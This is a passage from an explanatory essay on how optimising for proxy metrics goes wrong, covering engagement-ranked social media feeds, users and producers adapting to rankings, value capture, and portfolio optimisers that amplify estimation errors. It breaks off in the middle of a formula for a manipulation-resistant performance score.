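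- **v̄** is the average value of an item to the reflective self, until she has had enough.
- **W** is what she could gain in the same time by doing something else.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps her there for one more item with probability p, for a second with probability p², and so on. These add up to p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, each of which costs her W. Therefore

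utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective self also foresees all this. If her utility would be negative, she does not open the app, and both quantities are zero. The table gives examples with W = 1.

| Content | p | q | v̄ | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Better | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 10 | 11 |
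| More moreish | 5/6 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Better content doubles the length of her visits and more than doubles her utility. In this case, maximising engagement also maximises utility. Making the content more moreish also doubles the length of her visits, but it leaves her no better off than if she had stayed away. A platform that saw only the length of visits could not tell these two changes apart. If it kept making the content more moreish, her visits would get longer until p passed 5/6, and then she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

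Moreishness can also come with something the user values. Suppose that each increase in p raises v̄ by the same amount, as it might with comedy. From the same starting point, her utility is highest when p is about 0.55 and she views about 6 items. Engagement is highest when p is about 0.9 and she views between 14 and 15 items, but by then her utility is back to zero. The metric and the aim improve together only up to a point, as they did for the subscriber with ten hours a week for music.

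More generally, if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case could arise even without an impulsive self, for example if a long series of lessons replaced one short video that would have answered the user's question.

Conversely, maximising engagement is close to ideal if none of the content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, suppose moreishness p never exceeds 0.05, value v̄ always stays within 0.05 of 2, and the user would view 5 items of the best content. Maximising engagement then lowers her utility by at most about 0.6, from roughly 5. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one, whereas clickbait can get many views and have little value.

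The platform in this model is designed to make users happy rather than to make a profit, but it fails because it assumes that their behaviour shows what they want. A well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would have the same problem. Changing a company's incentives might therefore help less than critics hope, unless the company also got better evidence of what users want.

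The model simplifies a good deal. Real platforms record more than the length of a visit, including whether the user comes back. But the user in the model keeps coming back until her visits are worthless, so her departure reveals the problem late. The model also makes the more debatable assumption that the reflective self's wishes are the real ones. Someone who regrets watching a comedy last night may be forgetting how much she needed to laugh. Kleinberg and colleagues support the general picture by citing experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier.

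### An experiment on Twitter

Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted, in an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They preregistered their outcomes and analysis plan. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who took part 1,730 times in all. They used a browser extension, without Twitter's help, to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated tweets from both lists in random order.

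Twitter's ranking favoured angry tweets. Readers saw more anger in the ranked tweets than in the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. Among political tweets, 62% of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones, and 46% expressed hostility towards the tweeter's political opponents, compared with 38%. The ranked tweets also left readers feeling worse about their own opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. They made readers a little happier as well as angrier and more anxious, so the ranking seems to have favoured emotion in general, and anger much more than other emotions.

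For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they liked the tweets Twitter chose 0.06 standard deviations more than the chronological ones, though they liked the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations less. The experiment does not show that readers would prefer a feed without ranking, but 0.06 is a very small improvement for a ranking that greatly increases the time people spend on Twitter.

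The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted from the twenty or so they had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one. However, most of the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side did not. Ranking by stated preference might therefore reinforce echo chambers, where people hear mainly from those who agree with them. Twitter's own ranking, by contrast, increased the share of political tweets that came from opponents, from 11% in the chronological list to 16%.

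There were only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so they may have included few civil tweets from opponents that anyone wanted. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, much of the hostility disappeared and readers were just as satisfied. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Americans in general. Readers who feel worse about opponents just after reading a tweet may not feel that way for long. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) changed the order of posts in people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how hostile those people felt towards the other party.

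### What people say they want

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) reached a more hopeful view of stated preferences in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a much smaller study of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts from the same kinds of source, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but they had not engaged with those sources any more than with the others while scrolling. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown many more.

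The researchers counted a person as having a gap if she engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none. They wanted to interview people with a gap, so they dropped the four who didn't have one, leaving 20 participants. We can therefore learn a lot from the study about how such people explain themselves, but little about how common they are.

In the interviews, each participant designed a feed for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, by ranking 15 posts. These feeds resembled an engagement-sorted feed less than random orderings did. Participants ranked trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds mixed political views about as much as the engagement-sorted feed did. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers.

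The Twitter experiment suggests the opposite, and it is probably the better guide to what people would choose for themselves, because its participants rated tweets from their own feeds. Kim's participants designed feeds for imaginary readers, using posts that the researchers had balanced politically, while an interviewer listened. They may therefore have described what a good citizen ought to read. The imaginary readers were meant to reduce this *social desirability bias*, since participants did not have to defend their own habits. But this also meant that participants were choosing what they thought suitable for a stranger rather than what they wanted themselves.

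Stated preferences have other weaknesses. It is easier to say one wants more accurate news than to spend an evening reading it. People also have trouble predicting what they will enjoy. A subscriber who has never heard Ethiopian jazz cannot usefully say how much of it she wants. Answers may also depend on when someone asks, since a video that seemed delightful as it ended may seem a waste of time the next morning. The people who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them. Even a sincere, well-considered preference can be for something harmful, such as a feed in which only the other side gets insulted.

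Platforms also have far less survey data than behavioural data, by orders of magnitude according to Kleinberg and colleagues, and no platform could ask about every item. They suggest using surveys more narrowly, to find out where engagement can be trusted. A platform can keep using its behavioural records if changes that raise engagement also tend to raise satisfaction, but should rely on them less if those changes tend to lower it.

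Someone who gives five coins to science and then scrolls past every science post leaves conflicting evidence about what she wants. The two-selves model takes the coins as her true preference and the scrolling as weakness, but she may equally have been flattering herself with the coins. One way to find out would be to fill her feed with science for a month and then ask whether she wants to keep it.

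### The dispute over chronological feeds

The simplest alternative to ranking by engagement is to show the newest posts first. Australia has been consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, responded by telling Australian journalists on 10 September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed, and that satisfaction scores also fall sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

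Mosseri's explanation was that companies, brands and publishers fill up a chronological feed. He said that creators get drowned out "and then your friends get drowned out even more" (Schoon, 2026, *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*). He is not neutral. He was there to launch a series in which celebrities talk about how algorithms help them explore their interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*), and in late October he still opposed the plan (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*).

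Constantin objects that Australian legislators regard engagement and time on the platform as the harm, so Mosseri is warning them of the result they want. This answers Mosseri's claim about engagement well, but not his claim about satisfaction. In the two-selves example, halving a visit from ten items to five could lower the user's utility from 11 to 5 or raise it from 0 to 5. Engagement falls in both cases, but lower satisfaction would favour the first, which is Mosseri's view.

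Constantin takes the point about brands more seriously, but replies that professional accounts post so much because Instagram's ranking rewarded frequent posting. If so, a chronological feed might improve once those accounts had less reason to post so often.

Outsiders would need to know what Instagram asked, whom it asked, and how long those people had been using the chronological feed to judge the satisfaction scores. In the Twitter experiment, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, which fits the direction of Mosseri's claim but doesn't support a sharp fall in satisfaction. Instagram is a different service, though, and its users may follow more brands.

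A fair test would assign people to feeds at random, because those who choose a chronological feed probably differ from those who don't. It would need to last for months to give people time to unfollow the brands that were crowding out their friends. Another group could get a chronological feed of friends only. If that group were happy and the ordinary chronological group were not, users would be objecting to the clutter rather than the chronological order.

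The researchers should survey a random sample of everyone they assigned, including people who had stopped using the app. They could ask how satisfied people were and how long they had meant to stay. In the two-selves example, a user views ten items in either case, but wanted all ten if the content was better and only five if it was moreish. If people with the ranked feed stayed about as long as they intended and were more satisfied, Mosseri would be right. If they stayed much longer than they intended and were no more satisfied, most of the engagement lost with a chronological feed would be time they had not wanted to spend. Unwanted time should not be the only measure, because people who never open the app spend no unwanted time on it.

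If Australia passes its law, it could run part of this test itself by choosing at random which users get the prompt first. For a few months, researchers could compare those users with users still waiting for the prompt, and estimate the effect on people who switch because of it. They could also survey both groups themselves instead of depending on Instagram's survey.

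## How users and producers adapt to a ranking

If brands post several times a day because Instagram's ranking rewards it, they will keep doing so during a trial in which only a few users get a chronological feed. The trial would show how those users respond to the posts that exist now, but a permanent change would also affect which posts people make. Users who guess how a recommender works may also change what they click, and the recommender then learns from those clicks.

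### Likes as instructions

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs. They recruited 750 people and kept 657 after excluding technical failures, inattentive participants and a few extreme cases. They told a randomly chosen group that the study would find out what music the general population likes. They told the others that an algorithm would learn their own tastes and recommend songs to them at the end.

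All participants listened for five minutes as they would on Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes. They told another group that it would pay more attention to how long they spent on each song, and gave a third group no new information. The player chose songs at random in both sessions, so the groups differed only in what they believed about the algorithm.

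People who had heard about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for people who had heard about listening time. Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, skipped three more within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They apparently gave up some listening to tell the software more about their tastes.

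Participants in experiments often do what they think the researchers want, and an instruction that mentions likes is a strong hint. Cen and colleagues reply that people also changed behaviour nobody had mentioned. For example, those expecting recommendations used the pause and rewind controls more. But if people were acting only to improve their own recommendations, the hint about likes should have had more effect on those expecting recommendations. The researchers found no significant sign of this, which they call surprising. Some of the change may therefore have come from participants trying to be helpful. However, the promise of recommendations had a larger effect on people who often used music services, which fits self-interest better than helpfulness.

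Nearly half the participants said they did things like this on real platforms. In an earlier draft, Cen and colleagues counted only about 20% as definite cases. They classed another 38% as unclear, because someone who likes a song to show approval may or may not be thinking about future songs. In one of the clear cases, a participant who was not keen on Blink-182 gave one of the band's songs a thumbs-up to steer the recommendations towards rock. Others browsed privately or kept several accounts so that a friend's link would not affect what they saw next.

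Such habits make the logs harder to interpret. A recommender that treats a like as a reaction to the song would offer the Blink-182 listener more Blink-182. Users' beliefs about the software can also change the data even when their tastes stay the same. If a music service announced that it would now rely on listening time, and its subscribers reacted as the participants did, likes might fall by almost half. A model trained on older logs would register this as a large drop in the quality of its recommendations.

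Unlike the cobra breeders, these listeners want the system to succeed. Someone who doesn't click on a video she would enjoy, because she doesn't want forty more like it, gives better evidence of what she wants on reflection than if she had clicked. But the software cannot easily distinguish her choice from a lack of interest.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms got 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment with these clips. For about a week, the platform added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one clip, so it changed at most one video in a feed of roughly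 400 a day. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who got no bonus.

During the campaign, the group with the bonus spent 14.75% *more* time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more time overall. Only about 18% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the other group, so the effect on those who received one must have been much larger. After the platform removed the bonus, the group's overall use remained nearly 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded, and its night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

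Luo and colleagues attribute this to missing data. The recommender had seldom shown celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had collected little evidence of its mistake. The bonus led it to show these people a celebrity's videos, and many of them watched. The software then updated its estimate of their tastes and kept recommending related videos after the campaign. Over the next eight weeks, games rose from about 3.9% of recommendations to about 4.1%. The shares of anime and sport also rose, while those of books and news fell.

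The results did not fit the other explanations the researchers considered. If the clips had just been a novelty, their effect should have worn off quickly. If they had advertised celebrities, people should have become more willing to watch celebrity videos and similar ones in particular. Instead, people watched a larger share of the app's recommendations in almost every category. The recommendations themselves did shift towards the categories that celebrity fans tend to see, as one would expect if the software had changed its estimate of users' tastes.

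This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers inferred what the software had learned from the feeds rather than observing it directly. Celebrity entertainment gained much less than games did, which is odd if an interest in celebrities set off the change. The software also takes the time of day into account. If the campaign got people into the habit of staying up, they would have seen more of whatever the platform usually recommends at night, even if its estimate of their tastes had stayed the same. Comparing recommendations made at the same hour would help to separate the two explanations. The evidence for the lasting rise in use is stronger, because it comes from a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

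A one-week live test would have shown that this campaign was failing, but not that its effects would continue after it ended. Such tests can also understate an effect because both groups use the same recommender, and what it learns from one group may alter what it shows the other. Luo and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds.

They measured use rather than sleep or satisfaction. By their account, the recommender's predictions improved because it corrected a mistake about what people would watch. The campaign was meant to get people to bed, and better predictions made that harder.

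### What producers learn to post

Experiments on feeds usually test whether ranking changes the people who read them. The three-month trial on Facebook and Instagram did not find that it shifted political opinions, but a later experiment on X found that the algorithmic feed shifted some. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this debate leaves out a second effect. People who post notice which messages spread under a ranking by engagement, and the supply of messages available to everybody gradually changes. Clementson calls such a ranking a *selection environment*.

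Experiments on readers could find no effect even if ranking did real harm. If ranking led every newspaper to write angrier headlines, readers with a chronological feed would see them too, because ranked and chronological feeds draw on the same newspapers. Comparing these readers with those who have a ranked feed would miss the change.

Clementson's article is a commentary, so the claim about supply needs evidence from elsewhere. William Brady and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 people and found that users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. This could have been a coincidence of timing, but in experiments where the team controlled the likes, participants also learned to choose outraged posts when those received more likes.

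However, the likes came from other people, and ranking is only one reason some posts get more of them. Even on platforms without ranking algorithms, a user's lower-quality news posts get more engagement on average than the same user's better ones. Ranking by engagement adds to this advantage by showing popular posts to more people. Abolishing engagement ranking would therefore reduce the reward for lower-quality posts but not eliminate it.

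### Facebook pays for conversation

Facebook gave producers a new target in January 2018. Mosseri, who ran News Feed at the time, said in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018) that the aim was to make the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". According to Axios, the company would measure success by engagement, such as comments, instead of time spent. Facebook called the new metric *meaningful social interactions*. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

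The new metric had the same weakness as the invented feed in which a higher weight on replies moved a political insult to the top. In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* used internal documents it had obtained to publish the points Facebook gave each kind of interaction. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, ten substantial comments earned a post as many points as 300 likes, even if the comments were furious.

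Publishers had a strong reason to learn this, because they were competing for less room in the feed. Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed FYI*, had warned that people would see less public content, including news and posts from brands. The *Journal* reported that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best and that this encouraged publishers to make more of it. In an internal report from 2019, two Facebook researchers described a Polish political party whose social media team had changed its posts from half negative to 80% negative, and had said explicitly that the new ranking was the reason.

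The Polish figures are one party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party might prefer to blame Facebook for a nasty campaign. They are still unusually direct evidence, because most data on posts show what changed but not why. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true in some countries, but it does not explain why a party would change its posts in response to a new ranking.

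The feed could have become more divisive even if producers had not changed their behaviour. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model readers who arrive one after another and choose from a fixed set of articles. Each click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η. More popular articles rank higher and so attract more clicks. Readers with extreme views are more likely to like and share, and they do so for articles close to their own position.

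Suppose a moderate article and an extreme one each get 100 clicks, and 5 readers share the moderate article while 20 share the extreme one. If η, the weight on each share, is 0, both articles score 100. If η is 10, the moderate article scores 150 and the extreme one 300, so later readers see the extreme one first. In the model, a higher η increases engagement, but also misinformation and polarisation.

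Germano and colleagues also examined surveys from Italy and the United States. After the 2018 change, ideological extremism and hostility between political camps rose among people who used Facebook or formed their opinions online, relative to other people. This fits the model, but those groups might have diverged anyway. Italy held a general election that March, for example, and people who follow politics online may have reacted to it more strongly. The surveys also cannot show how much of any effect came from producers and how much from the ranking of existing posts.

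In September 2020, Facebook reduced the weight of the angry emoji in its ranking to zero. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and used the site as much as before, according to documents that *The Washington Post* reported on in 2021.

### When the score becomes the goal

The Polish party still wanted votes. It pursued Facebook's points as a means to them, and would presumably have posted whatever the points rewarded. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, in which the score replaces the goal. A person starts with values that are rich and subtle, or becoming so, and enters a setting that presents a simplified version of them, usually a number. The simplified version then comes to dominate her reasoning about what to do.

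A man might post recipes online because he likes his friends to cook them. The site shows him how many comments each recipe gets. At first he reads the comments to hear about his friends' dinners. After a year he thinks of his lentil soup as a failure because it got only four comments, even though his sister makes it every week. Nobody pays him for comments, and he isn't trying to fool anyone.

A person who games a score, by contrast, still knows that it differs from the goal. A cobra breeder knows that the city has no fewer snakes, and he would stop breeding them if the reward ended. The recipe writer would sincerely judge his page's success by the comments. This makes value capture harder to detect with the surveys that platforms use to check on engagement. People who have come to judge their time online by the numbers may report that they are satisfied whenever the numbers are good.

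Nguyen objects partly to where the numbers come from. Institutions need measures that mean the same thing to everyone, so they leave out whatever depends on a particular person or place. Someone who adopts such a measure as her own goal has a goal that nobody fitted to her life. Nguyen does not object to pursuing points as such. Board game players care intensely about points, but they stop when the game ends, whereas a follower count has no such end.

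Devotion to a score does not by itself show that value capture has occurred. One of Nguyen's main examples is the ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied in *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Many applicants rely heavily on a school's rank, where they might once have asked what kind of lawyer they wanted to become. But employers look at the rank too, so an applicant with a clear idea of her future may follow the ranking because it will help her get there.

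Better evidence would come from choices in which the score brings no outside benefit. Researchers could ask new recipe writers what they hope to achieve, then show comment counts to a random half of them for a year. At the end, each writer would choose privately between two recipes to post under a false name, one that friends had cooked and loved and one likely to draw more comments from strangers. If the writers who had seen the counts chose the second recipe more often, despite having started with the same hopes as the others, that would suggest capture. The researchers would also need to ask for reasons, because some writers might have learned from the counts that they enjoy entertaining strangers, which would be a change of mind rather than capture.

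Existing experiments address a similar question but don't settle this one. The marketing researcher Jordan Etkin (2016) found that when people could see a count of how much they had walked, coloured in or read, they tended to do more of it but enjoy it less. The count had affected their motives. It may have replaced the pleasure of walking as their goal, or just made a walk feel like work.

### What scores are good for

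A score can also improve on the aim that a person started with. Many people who want to be healthier have no definite idea of what to do, and some who think they walk a lot learn from a step counter that they don't. Someone who has a subtle idea of health but never exercises is not obviously better off than someone who meets a crude target. Beginners especially may need a simple goal before they can form a better one. For example, a new chess player may chase rating points for years and come to care about beautiful endgames along the way.

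Groups have even more reason to simplify. Ratings helped Denver's policymakers choose a police bullet even though they disagreed about what mattered most. If all the wards in a hospital count infections in the same way, instead of each keeping its own subtler idea of cleanliness, the hospital can compare them and find out which has a method worth copying. Nguyen accepts that large institutions need such measures to coordinate, but he objects to people adopting an institution's measure as a guide to their own lives.

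When a score conflicts with the purpose it was meant to serve, people's choices show most clearly whether they still use it as a guide or now pursue it for its own sake. A woman who counts her steps to stay healthy will stop at 6,000 if her knee starts to hurt. If she limps on until the counter reaches 10,000, her goal has become the number rather than her health.

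## How portfolio optimisers exploit errors and blind spots

The woman with the sore knee can feel when her step count has stopped serving her health, but software that divides an investor's savings between assets has only the estimates and the score that people supply. If an analyst overestimates an asset's return, the software puts too much money into that asset. If the score leaves out a risk, the software may take on a lot of it, because investors often earn higher returns for bearing risk. Economists have found that bad estimates often do so much damage that splitting the money equally works just as well.

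### From estimates to a portfolio

Much portfolio software builds on *mean-variance optimisation*, a method that the American economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. Its user supplies an expected return for each asset and a covariance matrix, which records how much each asset's return varies and how closely each pair of assets moves together. She also chooses a number γ for how strongly she dislikes risk. Let μ be the list of expected returns above the safe rate, Σ the covariance matrix, and x the list of fractions of her wealth to put in each asset. The software picks the x that maximises

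x′μ − (γ/2) x′Σx.

Here x′μ is the portfolio's expected return above the safe rate, and x′Σx is its variance. The best choice is

x = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ,

and any money left over stays in the safe asset. A more cautious investor keeps more in the safe asset but holds the risky assets in the same proportions, because γ scales every weight equally. These proportions also have the highest Sharpe ratio (average return above the safe rate, divided by its standard deviation) that the estimates allow. A weight can be negative, which means selling the asset short. The investor borrows the asset, sells it and has to buy it back later, so she gains if the price falls.

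If the estimates were correct and the investor cared only about mean and variance, no portfolio could be better for her than the optimiser's. But for 25 assets, the optimiser needs 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances. Analysts often estimate these from just five or ten years of past returns.

### Two almost identical assets

*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an example with two assets that both have an expected return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. Since the assets are practically the same, the best portfolio puts half the money in each. If an analyst estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the investor's money in the first asset and −535% in the second. For every £100 she has, she would sell £535 of the second asset short and buy £635 of the first.

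With equal variances, the two weights are proportional to 0.09 − 0.99 × 0.08 = 0.0108 and 0.08 − 0.99 × 0.09 = −0.0091. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0017, gives weights of 6.35 and −5.35. The weights are so extreme because the assets' ups and downs nearly cancel when one is owned and the other sold short, so a one-point difference in return looks like a nearly riskless profit. If the correlation were 0.5, the same mistake would change the split only from 50:50 to 59:41.

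The table treats all returns as returns above the safe rate.

| Portfolio | Expected return according to the estimates | True expected return | Standard deviation | True Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half in each asset | 8.5% | 8% | 19.9% | 0.40 |
| Optimised | 14.4% | 8% | 25.9% | 0.31 |
| Optimised, no short selling | 9% | 8% | 20% | 0.40 |

An error of this size is common. With ten years of data, the estimated gap between two such assets would be wrong by at least one percentage point about a quarter of the time.

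Michaud's *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989) argued that this is the main weakness of mean-variance optimisation, which tends to "maximize the effects of errors" in its inputs. The software favours assets with overestimated returns and underestimated risks, so the optimiser's curse affects the whole portfolio at once. Michaud wanted to keep the method because it combines a client's goals and constraints better than many improvised techniques do, but he recommended adjusting the inputs and adding sensible limits. Such limits can work well. In the last row of the table, where short selling is not allowed, the software puts everything in the first asset, which is almost as good as the ideal split.

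Mark Kritzman, who teaches finance at MIT, replied in 2006 that talk of error maximisation was hype. He argued that when assets are very similar, errors can change the weights a lot without doing much harm, because one asset is nearly as good as another. The table supports his argument only when the investor can't sell short. Michaud (2019), in *Comment on: Kritzman, M. 2006*, reran Kritzman's example of eight national stock markets in a simulation where investors had five years of data. The optimised portfolio would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37 with perfect estimates, but it averaged 0.30 with estimates from the data, while an equally weighted portfolio scored 0.35. Michaud runs a company that sells a rival kind of optimiser, but other researchers have found similar results with real returns.

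### The contest with equal weights

In about the fourth century, according to the Talmud, Rabbi Issac bar Aha advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand. Economists call this equal split across N assets the 1/N rule, which uses no data.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the equal-weight (1/N) portfolio with 14 models across seven sets of monthly returns. Each month, they chose each model's weights using the most recent data, usually ten years' worth, and recorded how the portfolio did in the following month. This measures performance *out of sample*, on data not used to choose the weights. None of the models was consistently better than 1/N in Sharpe ratio, in the amount of trading required, or in the safe return that an investor would accept instead of the portfolio.

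The monthly Sharpe ratios below come from the 2006 draft. The second column shows the highest ratio that basic mean-variance optimisation could achieve with weights chosen in hindsight.

| Assets | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised, out of sample | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National stock markets | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, with four market factors | 0.54 | −0.003 | 0.18 |

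Weights chosen with hindsight also fit the period's random movements, so their figures overstate what even perfect knowledge of the market could have earned. Out of sample, the method sometimes produced positions that no broker would allow. In one dataset, a weight reached about −3.8 million per cent.

Many of the other models were meant to deal with estimation error. Some pulled extreme estimates towards an average, much as Smith and Winkler's correction does for playlists. Others banned short selling, or left out expected returns and minimised variance. The most successful models combined minimum variance with a ban on short selling. They beat equal weights in some datasets, but no model did so consistently.

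DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data optimisation needs. Let S be the true monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio, E that of equal weights, and M the number of months of data. If the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns, optimising is better on average when

S² − E² > N/M.

The left side is what she could gain by optimising, and the right side is what she loses by estimating N expected returns from M months of data. Suppose S is 0.15 and E is 0.12. With 25 assets she needs more than 25/(0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,086 months. With three assets she needs 370. If the best portfolio had an S of 0.40, 172 months would be enough for 25 assets.

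DeMiguel and colleagues estimate that, for the American stock market, an optimiser needs around 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and 6,000 months with 50. Three thousand months is 250 years, longer than the New York Stock Exchange has existed. A shortage of data also helped Dawes's equal weights beat fitted ones at predicting students' grades.

Equal weights may also be closer to ideal than they look. They give the lowest possible variance when every asset has the same covariance with the group as a whole, and *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) reports that many real datasets come close to this condition. However, *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) points out that equal weights can beat the portfolio an investor estimates to be best and still be far from the true best portfolio.

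The original data ended in 2004. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023, which include the financial crisis and the pandemic. It again found no strategy that consistently beat equal weights. However, the optimising strategies had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio in 19 of the 72 comparisons, compared with five in the original study. About seven would be expected by chance if no strategy had any real advantage, and 12 of the 19 came from two datasets that share the same twenty portfolios.

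Longer records improved the results of basic mean-variance optimisation. When Gelmini and Uberti gave each model all the data so far instead of the last ten years, the method's monthly Sharpe ratio on American industries rose from 0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.22 for equal weights.

### The case for optimising

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) blames the inputs when optimised portfolios do badly. An analyst who extrapolates from a few recent years may predict that shares will lose money indefinitely, or that one country will outperform the others by an implausible margin. When the three used longer records, optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones. In a short restatement under the same title, Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) add that investors who weight equally treat everything people know about returns, risks and correlations as worthless.

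The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. DeMiguel and colleagues also concluded that errors in expected returns do much more harm than errors in covariances, and they offered 1/N as a benchmark rather than as advice. But bad return forecasts can't fully explain why optimisers failed to beat 1/N consistently, because the models that ignored expected returns also failed to do so.

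Allen, Lizieri and Satchell's *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (2019) considers an investor who can forecast returns a little better than chance. It finds that she gains substantially from optimising, even after transaction costs, and that she gains more when she has more assets to choose from, because each one is another chance to use her skill. DeMiguel and colleagues, by contrast, treat extra assets as a burden, because each one needs another estimate.

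Both results can be right, so the investor has to decide which kind she is. That is hard to learn from experience. Many people with no skill are sure they are skilled, and a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 takes about 16 years to produce a record two standard errors above zero.

### A fund with five good years

So far the Sharpe ratio has served as the measure of success. It has faults of its own, which better forecasts would not remove.

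Suppose a fund loses 40% in one month out of a hundred, and in the other months earns an average of 1% above the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 1%. People who sell insurance against stock market crashes have returns roughly like this, since they collect premiums for years and then have to pay out. The chance that the fund goes five years without a crash is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%.

Analysts usually annualise a monthly Sharpe ratio by multiplying it by √12. Over five years without a crash, the fund's annual ratio would therefore be about 3.5, higher than almost any fund manager achieves. But over the long run the fund averages 0.59% a month with a standard deviation of 4.2%, so its true annual ratio is about 0.5.

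The gap between 3.5 and 0.5 is a statistical error that a long enough record would correct. But even the true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 doesn't distinguish this fund from a steadier one with the same mean and standard deviation whose returns follow a bell curve. In the steadier fund, a 40% loss would be almost ten standard deviations below the average and would practically never happen. Most people saving for retirement would care which of the two funds they owned.

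Borrowing makes this worse. If an investor borrows at the safe rate to hold two and a half times as much of the crash-prone fund, her average return above that rate and her standard deviation are both multiplied by two and a half. The Sharpe ratio therefore stays the same, even though a crash would now wipe out all her money.

Rare large gains can also lower the Sharpe ratio. If the fund had a 1% chance of *gaining* 40% instead of losing it, it would be better than a fund that earned its usual 1% every month with no surprises. Yet its true annual ratio would be only 1.2, compared with 3.5 for the fund without surprises, because the rare gain adds more to the standard deviation than to the average. A program that maximised the Sharpe ratio could therefore improve its result by giving the gain away.

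### Measures that are harder to manipulate

In 2007 the financial economists William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch showed how fund managers who know nothing about the market can use these faults to raise their Sharpe ratios. One method is to sell options, which gives up rare large gains and accepts rare large losses in exchange for steady income. Another is to change the fund's risk partway through the measurement period, taking more risk after a bad start and less after a lucky one, so that ordinary months dilute the good ones less.

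Goetzmann and colleagues asked what a score would have to be like for such tricks not to raise it on average. With monthly returns r and a safe rate r_f, their answer is

score = [12/(1 − ρ)] × ln(average of [(1 + r)/(1 + r_f)]^(1 − ρ)),

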